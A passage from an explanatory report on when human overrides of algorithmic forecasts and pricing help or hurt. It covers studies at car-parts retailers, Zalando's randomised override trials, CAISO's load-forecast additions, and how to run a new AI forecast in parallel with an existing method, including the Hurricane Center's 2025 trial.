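For the concert that goes ahead, β is 210 ÷ 240 = 0.875, so the planner made 87.5% of the necessary change. An override helps if β is between 0 and 2. If β is below −1 or above 3, the override more than doubles the model's error, and Petropoulos and colleagues call it a "big loss". The override for the cancelled concert would also count as a big loss, since the model's error was zero. In the drug company's records, 25.4% of overrides were big losses.

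The next month's overrides depended on what had happened before. The table uses counts of these overrides and defines a very large change as one in the top quarter by size, after adjusting for how much each product's forecasts vary.

| Previous month's override | Next change was very large | Next override was a big loss | Next month's average error, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big loss in the wrong direction | 30% | 33% | 15.6% higher |
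| Big loss from going too far | 31% | 33% | 11.8% higher |
| Any other result | 23% | 23% | 1.7% lower |

Petropoulos and colleagues found that planners who had raised a forecast far too much were more likely to make another large increase. The researchers had expected planners to overreact to the latest error, for instance by cutting the next forecast after one that was much too high. When a very large change followed a big loss, the average error was 33% higher than the baseline's.

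Petropoulos and colleagues conclude that planners were probably acting on unreliable information, or misreading it, and persisted after poor results. They argue that a drug company's possible preference for surplus stock over a shortage would lead to steady, moderate increases, not occasional very large ones. They also considered whether planners had foreseen a real event but expected it too soon. In that case, the model should have made large errors when the event arrived, but its errors after two big losses in a row were smaller than usual.

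Some products may have big losses month after month simply because the model forecasts them very well, so even a modest change can more than double the error. The smaller model errors that count against a delayed event would also fit this explanation. A big loss can also be trivial, as when the model misses by one unit and the planner by three. The evidence that planners fail to learn from bad overrides is therefore suggestive, but weaker than the table makes it look.

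The drug company's records also differ from the four-company study on large changes. Very large overrides raised the average error by 7%, while small ones made almost no difference. Planners may make a large change because they have strong evidence, or only because they feel confident. *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2024) lists optimism and a large error in the previous forecast among the reasons planners make changes that don't come from new information.

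### New car parts and reluctant shop owners

The direction of an override is not a reliable guide either. In FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, Jen Choi, Ewelina Forker, Isabella Grabner and Karen Sedatole describe their study of a car parts retailer where downward overrides caused much of the trouble.

The retailer supplies nearly half a million different parts, but an average shop has room for about 25,000. A model recommends which parts each shop should stock, and a handful of managers can override it for thousands of shops. In the product category that Choi's team examined, managers overrode 48% of the recommendations. They made the right decision 53% of the time, counting the recommendations they were right to accept. In about 10% of all decisions, they accepted a recommendation they might have improved on. In 38%, they overrode one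 when they probably shouldn't have, which implies that only about one override in five was right.

Managers did better where the model had little history to work with. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand new part than for a five-year-old one, and nearly 6% higher for parts with volatile demand than for those with steady demand. These differences are small, but Choi's team found that overrides in such cases improved stocking decisions because managers anticipated changes in a part's chance of selling better than the model did. This fits the idea that private information is most valuable where data are thin.

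Pressure from shop owners had the opposite effect. Some of the shops belonged to the retailer and others to independent owners, who watched their cash more closely and saw the model as a ploy to sell them more stock. Managers overrode recommendations for the two kinds of shop about equally often, but 7% of the overrides were downward for company shops and 37% for independent shops. Many of these downward overrides kept out parts that would probably have sold.

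In the demand-forecasting records, planners did the most harm when they raised forecasts, perhaps because sales and marketing colleagues wanted higher numbers. At the car-parts retailer, the owners of independent shops wanted lower numbers. In both settings, overrides went wrong when they followed somebody's preference instead of evidence about demand. A company that automatically trusted reductions would miss the bad ones at the independent shops.

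### The load forecast in California

Outsiders usually see data on a company's overrides only when the company shares it with researchers. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs the electricity grid and wholesale power market for most of California, regularly publishes figures on its overrides. Its control-room operators can manually change the forecast of load, or electricity demand, that the market software uses to decide which power plants and batteries should run.

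They do so to correct for inaccuracies in the models and to create spare capacity that can increase its output quickly, according to the CAISO Department of Market Monitoring's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026). Changes made for the second reason add a safety margin rather than correct the forecast.

California's grid operator, CAISO, clears its real-time market in stages, including one about an hour ahead, one for each 15 minutes and one for each five minutes. Operators' changes to the load forecast are largest in the early evening, when solar output falls and other sources have to replace it. In 2025, for the hour ending at 7pm, they added an average of about 1,400 megawatts (MW) to the forecast in the 15-minute market, but only 430 MW in the five-minute market.

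Most of the regular evening addition looks like a safety margin. If operators had added 1,400 MW because they knew demand would be that much higher than forecast, the five-minute market would have needed a similar correction, unless its newer forecast already reflected that information. The additions also depend on the time of day. They grew sharply in 2017 during the steep morning and evening changes in net load (demand minus wind and solar output), and their evening peak was even higher in 2023 and 2024 than in 2025. News about unusual events doesn't arrive at the same hours every day. A model that always forecast too low in the evening could produce a similar pattern, but the data team could correct that error in the model.

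Some of the largest additions seem to have been responses to events. Most of the midday additions of 2,500 MW or more came on 14 and 15 March 2025, when solar output was unusually low and some power sources deviated from their expected output, possibly because of the weather. Most of the extreme evening additions came in late May, during a record-breaking heat wave. The published averages combine these responses with the routine margin.

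The margin also affected prices. When operators raise the load forecast, the market has to schedule more supply, as if customers were going to use the extra power. The CAISO Department of Market Monitoring found that the larger additions in the 15-minute market contributed to higher prices there than in the five-minute market during the evening peak. It publishes the size and timing of the additions but not whether they brought the forecast closer to actual load, so its figures can't be used to calculate their forecast value added. Even a low value would be a poor reason to criticize the additions, because operators intended them as a margin.

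CAISO has since cut the real-time additions sharply. In January 2026, CAISO's *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2026) described changing the load forecast as "a ubiquitous practice" and reported on a pilot programme to tackle its root causes. The pilot ran from late December to early March. In April, CAISO's *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2026) reported that additions in peak hours had averaged 50 MW in January and February, down from 1,400 MW in the same months of 2025. Operators changed the hour-ahead forecast 1.3% of the time in January and 0.5% in February.

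The available results give little sign that the market was worse off without the extra megawatts. Power transfers planned in the 15-minute market matched those in the five-minute market more closely. In most five-minute intervals, more capacity was available to respond in the next interval than a year earlier, even though the additions had been intended partly to create such capacity. Prices were low over the quarter as a whole despite a winter storm.

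CAISO's pilot was an uncontrolled comparison of two winters, and battery storage grew between them. Winter is also an easier test than a summer heat wave. The pilot is good evidence that the grid could manage without most of the routine additions in winter, but it doesn't show that operators should never make them. In August 2026, a market participant was still asking for more analysis of what drives the real-time additions and how they affect the market, and CAISO was considering the request (CAISO, 2026).

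CAISO had already linked some of its day-ahead margin to an explicit percentile. After the main day-ahead market, it runs another process to make sure enough plants will be available. In 2025, it could add an allowance for uncertainty to the load forecast used in that process. It set the allowance to cover the 97.5th percentile of net load uncertainty on 4% of days, the 75th on 11% and the 50th on 33%, and added nothing on the other 52%.

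Since 1 May 2026, the day-ahead market has bought flexible capacity for this uncertainty as a separate product with its own price, so operators no longer have to rely mainly on the forecast to obtain it. They can still raise the load forecast under written conditions. In June they did so for 19 hours over two days, by up to 810 MW, according to the July meeting of CAISO's *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2026).

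Buying the margin separately makes its cost visible, but someone still has to decide how large the margin should be. The market monitor points out that CAISO rarely chose the 97.5th percentile when it set the old allowance. The monitor also warns that the demand curve for the new reserve, which determines how much the market will pay for each amount, may be much too high in most hours.

### Chosen cases, lost sales and profit

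Forecast value added compares the original forecast with the planner's override for the same case. This is better than comparing the products planners changed with those they left alone, because planners may step in on the hardest cases, where errors are large with or without an override. The result still applies only to the kinds of cases planners chose to change. Large reductions may have improved accuracy because planners made them only when they had strong evidence. If a manager then asked for more of them, planners would have to make some without that evidence, and the advantage could disappear.

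The calculation also leaves out useful overrides that nobody made. When a planner leaves a forecast alone, the value added is zero, whether the planner was right to trust the model or didn't know about a concert that would affect demand. Choi's team tried to estimate these missed overrides, but most override records contain no information about them.

The plan can also change the outcome used to judge the forecast. Suppose the shops would have sold 1,240 cases on the day of the concert. The planner raises the model's forecast from 1,000 to 1,210, but the warehouse ignores the change and sends only 1,000. If the shops have no other stock, they sell 1,000 cases. An analyst who treats those sales as demand will conclude that the model was perfect and that the override increased the error by 210 cases. If the warehouse instead sends 1,210, the shops sell them all, and the same calculation shows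 that the override reduced the error by 210 cases, even though demand was the same.

The car-parts retailer has this problem too. A shop can't sell a part from its shelves if a manager has decided not to stock it, so researchers have to estimate what would have sold. If a planner raises a forecast too much, the shop may cut the price or give the product more space to clear the surplus, and the extra sales then make the forecast look more accurate than it was. Electricity operators have less of this problem, because raising the load forecast doesn't lead most customers to use more power.

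Even with perfect demand data, a more accurate forecast isn't necessarily more profitable, because a missing case costs the warehouse €3 and a surplus one only €1. If demand is 1,240 cases and the warehouse sends exactly the number forecast, an override to 1,210 leaves it 30 cases short, which costs €90. A less accurate override to 1,300 leaves 60 surplus cases, which cost €60.

Average error can also understate the value of overrides. Petropoulos and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Syntetos and others in which overrides improved accuracy and significantly reduced inventory costs. To measure the effect on profit directly, a company has to allow overrides in randomly chosen cases and block them in the rest.

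## Field experiments that allowed or blocked overrides

If a warehouse sends 1,300 cases on a Saturday instead of 1,000, its records can't show what sending 1,000 would have earned. An experiment can estimate the effect of overrides by comparing many of them. Planners make their changes as usual, the company randomly selects which ones to act on, and it then compares profit in the two groups. Because the split is random, both groups should contain a similar mix of easy and hard cases and of good and bad reasons for overriding. With enough cases, a clear difference in profit can be attributed to the overrides.

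The draw also deals with lost sales, because similar shops that stocked a part show roughly what it would have sold in the others.

If a company tells some planners that they may no longer override forecasts, they may work differently because they know about the trial. If it instead lets all planners propose changes and ignores some without telling them, planners propose the same changes whether or not those changes are used, and the company can limit its comparison to the items planners wanted to change.

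Some studies are called field experiments even though they did not use random assignment. Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, compared three levels of human involvement in forecasts for about 1,888 SKUs that a consumer-goods company supplied to a large Chinese online retailer. They matched products on turnover, price, segment and category, and measured accuracy, not profit. People helped most with forecasts that had long horizons and low uncertainty. But matched products can still differ in what planners know about them, and random assignment would have balanced out those differences.

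### Vetoes on removing car parts

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports a trial at an American retailer of replacement car parts. The company had built an algorithm that flagged underperforming parts for removal, to free shelf space. The algorithm forecast demand for each part in each store from data including local car registrations, weather and product histories (George Mason University, *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*). The company's buyers could veto a removal, and did so more than half the time.

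For 12 months, the retailer honoured the vetoes in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random. The trial covered more than 30,000 products. Stock in this trade turns over only about once a year, so a few weeks of sales would have given little evidence of whether a part was worth stocking.

The stores that honoured the vetoes were 5.77% less profitable than those that followed the algorithm, but the vetoes raised profit on parts new to the market by more than 23%. The loss came from mature and declining parts, which made up the vast majority of the range. If new parts brought in, say, 5% of profit, a 23% gain on them would raise total profit by only about 1.2%.

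Kesavan and Kushwaha attribute the gain on new parts to early news that buyers get from suppliers. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually goes to a dealer, who orders parts from manufacturers such as Bosch. The manufacturers therefore see demand for a new part before an independent retailer has much sales history for it. In interviews, the researchers learned that buyers and suppliers exchange this kind of information all the time.

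That would be private information in the full sense, and it fits the results. But the retailer randomised only whether to honour vetoes, so the experiment did not test whether hearing from suppliers helped buyers. Buyers may also have done well on new parts because the algorithm had no sales history for them and forecast them badly, so general experience of similar parts was enough to beat it.

Kesavan and Kushwaha suggested asking buyers for their knowledge earlier in the process. For instance, buyers could choose which products the company should carry and leave the algorithm to divide the stock among stores.

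### Merchants change the forecast

Kesavan and Kushwaha later ran a trial with Dayton Steele that also moved human judgment to an earlier step. At an American car-parts chain, 24 merchants could change the demand forecasts that an inventory algorithm then used to make stocking decisions. For a comparison group of products, the algorithm used its own forecasts unchanged.

Kesavan and colleagues report that letting merchants change the forecasts raised profit by 4.92% on average in a trial of 17,476 SKUs from 96 suppliers. The average product was added to about five stores and removed from about 21.

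The two groups of products were similar beforehand in margin, inventory, supplier size and the share of new products. The largest gap was in markup, and it narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level. In *Web Appendix to “Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs”*, Kesavan and colleagues recalculate the result in seven ways, including changing the cost of holding stock, dropping the most extreme 2% of observations and leaving out products that never sold. Merchants' changes raised profit in every version, though the size of the estimates varies considerably.

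Kesavan and colleagues ranked products by gross margin, meaning units sold in the previous year multiplied by the margin on each unit. The top 20% of products produced 97.3% of the total gain. The term "high-margin" is slightly misleading, because the top half of the ranking had almost the same margin per unit as the bottom half but sold more units.

The top two tenths also brought in about 83% of all gross margin, so they would have produced about 83% of the gain if the merchants had raised profit by the same percentage on every product. The gain was therefore only somewhat more concentrated in those tenths than gross margin was.

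In the third and fourth tenths from the bottom, the merchants' changes significantly reduced profit. Based on these figures, if the company had used their changes only in the top three tenths, the total gain would have been about 7% larger, with 70% fewer products to review. A company that copied this rule would probably see a smaller benefit, because the 7% estimate comes from the same results used to choose the cut-off.

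Newness again mattered when Kesavan and colleagues estimated its effect together with those of margin and supplier size. Being new added about ten times as much to the gain per product as coming from a large supplier did. Only 521 of the products were new, though, so merchants could not get this added gain on most of the range.

### Accuracy and profit come apart

The forecast trial measured both forecast errors and profit, so it can show whether one is a good guide to the other. Established products provide the clearest test. The table gives the effect of letting merchants change the forecasts. Squared error is calculated after dividing each forecast by the number of stores under review.

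| Established products | Change in mean squared error | Change in profit, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-margin half | −0.55 | +0.118 |
| Lower-margin half | +0.53 | −0.008 |

The merchants' changes reduced forecast error for higher-margin products and increased it for lower-margin ones, and the two effects almost cancelled out. Across all established products, mean squared error was 2.26 with the algorithm alone and 2.25 with the merchants' changes. A company that looked only at this average would miss the clear rise in profit in the higher-margin half, where more money was at stake. Only that profit gain has strong statistical support. The fall in error in the higher-margin half is significant only at the 10% level, and the rise in the lower-margin half is not significant.

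The merchants' changes also added significantly more profit on products from large suppliers than on those from small ones, but they improved accuracy only slightly in both groups, and by nearly the same amount. For new products, however, the merchants cut mean squared error from 5.98 to 2.35, and profit also rose.

Forecast value added is still useful, but an equally weighted average across SKUs can miss most of the benefit. Weighting each product's error by what the product earns would reflect profit more closely, though it would still count surpluses and shortages equally.

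### How Zalando ranked its managers' discounts

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two trials in which the fashion retailer Zalando tested price overrides. Three of the four researchers worked for the company, and the fourth was affiliated with it.

Each week, a model forecasts demand for every product in every country at 15 possible discounts. An optimiser then picks a discount between 0% and 70% that should maximise profit, subject to limits such as a maximum weekly price change. Category managers, who each specialise in an area such as men's outdoor sportswear, can propose a different discount. They can only lower the price, and they propose the same discount for all countries. Pricing managers approve or reject these proposals in batches that can contain thousands of products. They compare the overall discount level with each country's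 targets but don't check individual prices.

*Setting optimal prices during a sales event steered by humans* (Gouttes, 2024), a presentation on Zalando's pricing, gives three reasons why people have to override the model. Managers are responsible for financial targets, they have to coordinate with departments such as logistics and marketing, and the model lacks data on some events, such as a competitor's aggressive campaign or the European football championship. At the time, overrides covered about 7% of daily prices and accounted for about 15% of revenue and 7% of profit.

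To limit the risk to the business, Zalando began with a pilot that covered only the overrides it expected to do worst. It ranked overrides by the predicted difference in profit margin between the manager's price and the algorithm's. In a simplified, invented example, a jacket costs Zalando €40 and has a list price of €100.

- The algorithm chooses a 20% discount. The model predicts ten sales at €80, for a profit of 10 × €40 = €400.
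- The manager proposes a 40% discount. The model predicts 18 sales at €60, for a profit of 18 × €20 = €360.

The override scores −€40. A pair of boots has the same cost and list price as the jacket, but the limit on weekly price changes holds the algorithm to a 10% discount. The model predicts two sales and a profit of €100 at that discount. The manager proposes 30%, and the model predicts six sales and a profit of €180. That override scores +€80, so it ranks above the jacket override.

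The pilot covered the bottom half of this ranking in 12 countries, or 32,897 products and 124,923 combinations of product and country. If blocking an override makes one pair of boots more expensive, some shoppers will buy a similar pair instead, which would distort a comparison of the two. Zalando therefore grouped similar products into 5,593 clusters. For 15 days, it applied the category managers' discounts in half of the clusters and blocked them in the rest. The managers didn't know about the trial.

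### What a 237% increase means

Blocking the overrides in the pilot raised prices by about 30%, cut sales by 65% and revenue by 60%, and increased profit by 237%. The last figure is easy to misread. Huelden and colleagues calculate it as

change in profit from blocking ÷ |profit the same items would have made with the overrides|

The vertical bars mean that a loss counts as a positive number. The increase is therefore 237% both for an item that would have earned €1 and earns €3.37 after blocking, and for one that would have lost €1 and earns €1.37. When the starting profit is close to zero, a gain of a few cents produces a very large percentage.

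Huelden and colleagues again split the pilot's overrides, this time into those with better and worse predictions. Profit rose by 144% in the worse group and by 477% in the better one, but the better group's gain in euros was 58% smaller. Its percentage was larger only because its starting profit was so small. The two groups' starting profits also had opposite signs, so one group, probably the one with worse predictions, was losing money with the overrides in place.

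The 237% applies to the less promising half of the overrides, over 15 days. It therefore doesn't mean that Zalando's profit more than tripled, or that a typical override destroys most of a product's profit. It is still good evidence that blocking those overrides raised profit during the trial, because the estimate is large compared with its margin of error.

However, fifteen days may be too short to judge a discount. Category managers often lower prices to clear stock that is selling worse than expected. Blocking the discounts left much more of that stock unsold, and some of it may have needed deeper discounts later in the season.

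### Blocking every override

Zalando's next trial lasted 13 days and covered the company's whole product range in eight countries, with about 650,000 products and five million combinations of product and country. In the treatment group, Zalando blocked every override, whatever its predicted quality. The table shows the effects of blocking in both trials, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

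| Overrides blocked | Sales | Revenue | Profit | 95% interval for profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot: worse half only | −65% | −60% | +237% | +178% to +295% |
| Whole range: all overrides | −39% | −38% | −13% | −29% to +4% |
| Whole range: worse half | −27% | −21% | +11% | −9% to +30% |
| Whole range: better half | −50% | −51% | −32% | −54% to −11% |

Blocking all overrides had no statistically significant effect on profit. The confidence interval ranges from a large loss to a small gain, so the result does not rule out an effect. Across all products in the trial, including the great majority for which managers had made no overrides, profit fell by an estimated 4%, which was also not statistically significant.

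The result is much clearer for the better half of the overrides. Blocking them reduced profit by about a third, so the managers had been adding value.

Evidence for blocking the worse half of overrides is less consistent than the pilot suggested. Overrides below the median in the whole-range trial correspond to those Zalando selected for the pilot, but blocking them raised profit by only 11%, and the true gain could have been zero. Huelden and colleagues attribute the lack of statistical significance to the smaller sample, but that can't be the full explanation, since the interval stops at 30%. The percentage gains are hard to compare because the starting profits differed, but prices and sales also moved about twice as much in the pilot. The managers' discounts were probably deeper in the pilot and so did more harm.

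Huelden and colleagues published their account as a discussion paper in March 2024. Tobias Werner, one of the four researchers, later listed it on his CV as submitted to a journal. The online summary *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing* mentions no journal version.

### What the ranking can't see

Both trials support screening overrides by predicted quality, and Huelden and colleagues recommend it. Zalando already had the forecasts it needed, so the method required no further engineering. But the ranking relies on the same kind of demand forecast as the algorithm the manager wants to correct.

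Suppose a competitor starts a large campaign, and the model has no data on it. At €80, only four jackets will now sell, for a profit of €160. At the manager's price of €60, 12 will sell, for a profit of €240. The override raises profit by €80, but the ranking still scores it at −€40 and would place it among the first to block. Such screening works best against overrides made without new information. It could also block overrides that respond to events missing from the model, unless managers have another way to get them approved.

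Gouttes also points out that Zalando never discounts its best-sellers heavily but gives slow sellers very high discounts. The model's forecast of how a best-seller would sell at half price therefore relies on data from slow sellers. As a result, the predicted margin is least reliable when an override proposes an unusual price.

The better half of the overrides may not have reflected much private information either. Huelden and colleagues believe that managers helped largely by going beyond the algorithm's limits when its own forecasts also supported a lower price, as with the boots. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, Zalando could have captured part of the gain by loosening those limits.

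There is more evidence on why the other overrides did harm. When Zalando blocked overrides, discounts for the same product varied more between countries, which confirms that managers had been making prices more uniform. A discount that suits Germany may be too deep for Switzerland. But no managers in the trials could set a different discount for each country, so the trials can't show how much of the loss came from uniform pricing.

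### Why the car-parts trials had opposite results

Buyers at one car-parts retailer reduced profit when they vetoed an algorithm's decisions to remove parts from the shelf. In a later trial in the same trade, merchants raised profit by changing demand forecasts. One possible reason for the difference is that the merchants changed an input and left the decision to the algorithm. They only had to judge demand, whereas a buyer vetoing a removal had to weigh demand for the part against every other use of the shelf. The merchants could also make small changes in either direction, while the buyers could only keep a part or let it be removed.

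This is plausible, but neither trial tested it. A test would require one company to assign some planners to change forecasts and others to change decisions over the same period. Zalando's managers overrode decisions too, and the better half of their overrides raised profit, so overriding a decision isn't always harmful.

Laboratory evidence offers some support for changing the input. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises eight experiments by Flicker (2025) on a method that takes a manager's forecast, corrects it for bias and converts it into a range of likely demand for an inventory decision. The method outperformed both the managers' own orders and the comparison algorithms.

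Product age is better supported as an explanation for differences within each trial. Both trials found larger benefits for new products, as did the study of stocking records in FM magazine. But product age can't easily explain why the trials' overall results had opposite signs. New products made up only 3% of the range in the forecast trial, and profit also rose on higher-margin established products. In the veto trial, overrides of mature products lost money.

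Kesavan and colleagues organise their results around merchants' motivation, opportunity and ability. They use margin as a proxy for motivation, since merchants have more reason to take care over products that earn more. A lack of sales history indicates an opportunity to improve on the algorithm, and large suppliers indicate ability, perhaps because they have more information to share with merchants. All three were associated with larger profit gains.

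These comparisons show where merchants' changes helped, but not why, because no one randomly varied merchants' incentives or supplier contacts. Merchants changed forecasts for higher-margin established products slightly more often than for the rest (82% against 79%) and by larger amounts (17% against 13% on average), which is consistent with their taking more care over those products. But the stocking decisions for higher-margin products also affected nearly five times as many stores, so the same improvement in a forecast would have been worth more even without extra effort.

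The companies' algorithms, the merchants' experience and the years of the trials may also have differed. With only one trial of each kind, there is no way to separate their effects from that of the type of override.

### Few planners and no trial of events

These experiments are less general than the number of products suggests. The forecast trial's 17,476 SKUs give a precise estimate, but only for 24 merchants at one company. A few merchants with unusually good supplier contacts could account for much of the gain, and merchants at another company might have no such contacts. All four trials took place in retail, and none covered staffing, transport or energy.

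The experiments assigned stores, products or clusters of products to conditions, and none randomised overrides specifically around unmodelled events. Their results therefore average over every reason for an override, including habit, stock levels, supplier news and perhaps local events such as football matches. An average close to zero could hide a few very valuable responses to events among many pointless changes. Trials of 13 or 15 days may also contain hardly any events.

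A company could run the missing experiment by having planners record an event with each override and then ignoring a random half of those overrides. This would be expensive when the planners are right. For the concert Saturday, ignoring the planner's decision to send 1,300 cases raises the expected cost from €90 to €630, so ignoring ten such overrides would add about €5,400 in expected costs. If the company followed another ten, average costs in the two groups should differ by about €540, give or take €270, which is enough to detect the benefit. Real events vary far more than this, so a company would need more of them, probably from many sites.

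The company could reduce the cost by using the random draw only for events where planners are unsure whether to act. Ignoring those overrides costs the least on average, and the company has the most to learn from them.

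## Running an AI forecast beside the existing method

An organisation can compare an old and a new forecasting method more directly than it can measure what its overrides earn. Both methods can forecast the same Saturday, and the outcome shows the error of each, but the warehouse can't send both 1,000 and 1,300 cases that day to compare the results. A period in which both methods forecast the same outcomes is called a parallel run. The most cautious kind is a shadow run, in which planners don't see the new forecast and nobody acts on it.

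### From past data to live orders

A careful introduction starts with a test on past data, often called a back-test. For each past Saturday, the data team gives the AI model only what was known on the Thursday before, then compares its forecast with what happened. This is an easy way to reject a bad model, but it can make a mediocre one look good. Past data are usually cleaner than live data, because late files have arrived and someone has corrected the mistakes. The team may also have tried many versions and kept the one that happened to do best on the test period.

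In a shadow run, the model has to forecast real future days from whatever data arrive. This reveals broken data feeds and forecasts that come too late to use. *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Center, the US agency that forecasts Atlantic and eastern Pacific hurricanes, handles late model runs. The 12:00 run of the main American weather model finishes at about 16:00, an hour after the Center publishes its own forecast. Forecasters therefore use the 06:00 run, adjusted to the storm's current position, and the Center scores that version. Similarly, if an AI forecast arrives at 10:00 but orders close at 09:00, a fair test uses the previous day's AI forecast.

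The next step is a visible parallel run, in which planners see both forecasts but still plan from the old one. The organisation learns whether planners understand the new forecast and how they change it. Planners may also spot faults that don't show up in the average error, such as a model treating a closed shop as an open shop with no customers.

During limited live use, the AI forecast determines orders at a few sites. The organisation cannot measure the waste, shortages and overtime that result from acting on the forecast until this stage. Choosing the sites at random, as the override trials did with stores and products, prevents anyone from picking the easy ones.

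In the last stage, all sites switch to the AI forecast, but the old method keeps running in the background so that planners can return to it. A full switch can cause problems that a few sites are too small to cause, such as a supplier running out because every warehouse raised its order on the same day. It also changes the sales data that the data team later uses to retrain the model, because the AI forecast now determines stock, and stock limits sales.

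### What to record

At every stage, the organisation should log both forecasts, the planner's number, the decision and the outcome, each with a time. During a visible parallel run, the entries for the concert Saturday might look like this:

| Entry | Cases | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Old method's forecast | 1,000 | Thursday 06:00 |
| AI forecast | 1,040 | Thursday 06:20 |
| Planner's forecast | 1,210 | Thursday 10:00 |
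| Quantity sent | 1,300 | Friday 14:00 |
| Quantity sold, with stock left in every shop | 1,240 | Saturday 22:00 |

The old method missed by 240 cases, the AI by 200 and the planner by 30. The AI was 40 cases closer than the old method, and the planner, who knew about the concert, could have corrected either forecast. If the log contained only the planner's final forecast, the AI would seem 170 cases less accurate than the old method. A company that compares a raw AI forecast with numbers its planners have already improved may reject a better model. If its planners usually make forecasts worse, the same comparison makes the AI look better than it is.

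The times show what information was available for each forecast. The log should also include the model version and whether the planner had seen the AI forecast before entering a number.

### How many days are enough

Suppose the AI's daily error is 0.5 percentage points smaller than the old method's on average, and the daily difference has a standard deviation of 4 points. The number of days needed for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, using a test at the 5% level, is

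((1.96 + 0.84) × 4 ÷ 0.5)² ≈ 500

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call power. At one site, 500 days is more than 16 months.

An eight-week pilot covers 56 days and would detect this improvement only about 15% of the time, so its most likely result is "no significant difference" even though the AI is better. Eight weeks would be long enough to detect a difference of about 1.5 points.

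Forecasting the same days with both methods saves a lot of time. Suppose each method's error has a standard deviation of 10 points, mostly because some days are hard for both to forecast. If the company used the old method in one period and the AI in another, it would need about 6,300 days of each to compare them. California's grid operator used this weaker approach when it compared one winter with the previous one.

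The figure of 500 applies if each day's difference is unrelated to the next day's, but a warm spell might favour the same method all week. If the correlation between neighbouring days is 0.3 and shrinks by the same factor with each additional day between them, the company needs (1 + 0.3) ÷ (1 − 0.3) = 1.86 times as many days, or about 930.

Adding sites shortens the run, but shared weather and holidays limit the gain. Ten unrelated sites would need 50 days each. If the differences at any two sites on the same day have a correlation of 0.2, the company needs 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as much data, or about 140 days at each of the ten sites.

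### Events that a pilot may miss

A parallel run long enough to compare ordinary days may still show very little about unmodelled events. If such an event affects a site on 1% of days, the chance that an eight-week pilot at one site contains none is

0.99⁵⁶ = 57%

The average can also hide how the forecast performs when an event occurs. An AI forecast that is 0.6 points better than the existing method on 99% of days and 9.4 points worse on the other 1% still has an average advantage of 0.5 points.

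With ten sites, the chance of seeing no event in eight weeks falls to 0.4%, and the company can expect five or six events. Adding sites helps with local events such as concerts and road closures. A national transport strike affects all ten sites at once, so the company is no more likely to observe one in eight weeks with ten sites than with one.

Five or six events are enough to find obvious faults but not to compare accuracy, because errors vary much more on event days. If the difference in error between the two methods has a standard deviation of 30 points on those days, detecting an average difference of 10 points takes about 70 events. Ten sites would need roughly two years to record that many.

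Replaying past events is faster than waiting for new ones. The data team chooses, for example, 70 past strikes, concerts and closures. It should take them from a calendar or a list of permits, because people choosing from memory tend to leave out events that made no difference. The team runs both methods on the data available before each event, and planners enter their own forecasts after receiving the messages that arrived at the time. The AI model must not have been trained on those days, and planners from another site are less likely to remember what happened.

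Planned drills can test people and procedures but not a model's accuracy, because there is no real demand to compare the forecast with. In one drill, the company might put an invented road closure into a copy of the planning system and see whether planners notice it, change the forecast before the deadline, and get the change through to the vans. In another, the AI forecast fails to arrive and planners have to go back to the old method.

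### Comparisons that mislead

Lost sales can make a good override look like a mistake, and they also distort a shadow run in the old method's favour. The old method still determines the stock, so when it forecasts too little and the shops sell out, recorded sales match its forecast and the AI's higher forecast looks too high.

Leaving out the days when shops sold out is only a partial remedy, because those are mostly days of high demand and dropping them favours whichever method forecasts lower. It is better to estimate the unmet demand, for instance from sales in the hours before the shelves emptied, or to test the AI's orders in live use.

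In a visible parallel run, planners can see the AI forecast, so their own forecasts no longer show what they would have done without it. If they move towards good AI forecasts, their accuracy improves and the AI's advantage seems to shrink. To avoid this, the company can have planners enter their own forecast before the AI's appears, or show the AI forecast only to a randomly chosen half of them.

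The choice of period can also change the result. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that one storm, Hurricane Melissa, raised the main American model's average position error for the 2025 Atlantic season by roughly 20–30% in forecasts made four to seven days ahead, an effect that a comparison ending in September would have missed.

A crude benchmark helps to show whether a period was easy or hard to forecast. The hurricane forecasters use one based only on past storms and the current storm's recent behaviour, with no data on the state of the atmosphere. In the 2025 Atlantic season, the forecasters' errors in predicting wind speed were up to 50% larger than in the previous five years. The benchmark's errors were up to 90% larger, which suggests that the storms had become harder to predict and the forecasters hadn't become worse. A warehouse could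 use sales on the same day of the previous week as its benchmark.

### DeepMind's first hurricane season

One of the best-documented parallel runs of an AI forecast took place at the National Hurricane Center in 2025. Traditional weather models solve equations for the physics of the atmosphere. The AI model, built by Google DeepMind, instead learned from decades of weather data and nearly 5,000 past cyclones, and it produces 50 scenarios for each storm.

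Google DeepMind first back-tested its cyclone model on the storms of 2023 and 2024. According to its *How we're supporting better tropical cyclone prediction with AI* (2025), the model's five-day forecasts were on average 140 km closer to the storm's true position than those of the leading physics-based ensemble (a set of many model runs), from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A research group at Colorado State University also evaluated the model and judged it at least as good as the best models in use. Kate Musgrave, who led that evaluation, said she looked forward to confirming the result with real-time forecasts.

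By June 2025, the Center's forecasters could see the model's live predictions beside those of the physics-based models. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett calls the season one of experimentation. The Center and its partners tested the AI tools before using them in any operational decision, and forecasters began to draw on them as they gained experience.

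The Center's scoring rules predate the AI model. Every six hours, the Center forecasts a storm's position and maximum wind speed for up to five days ahead. After the season, it compares these forecasts with a reconstruction of what the storm did. It compares methods only on cases that all of them forecast, and leaves out any model that was available less than two-thirds of the time. DeepMind's model had no forecasts for the start of the season, so the comparison omits the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific.

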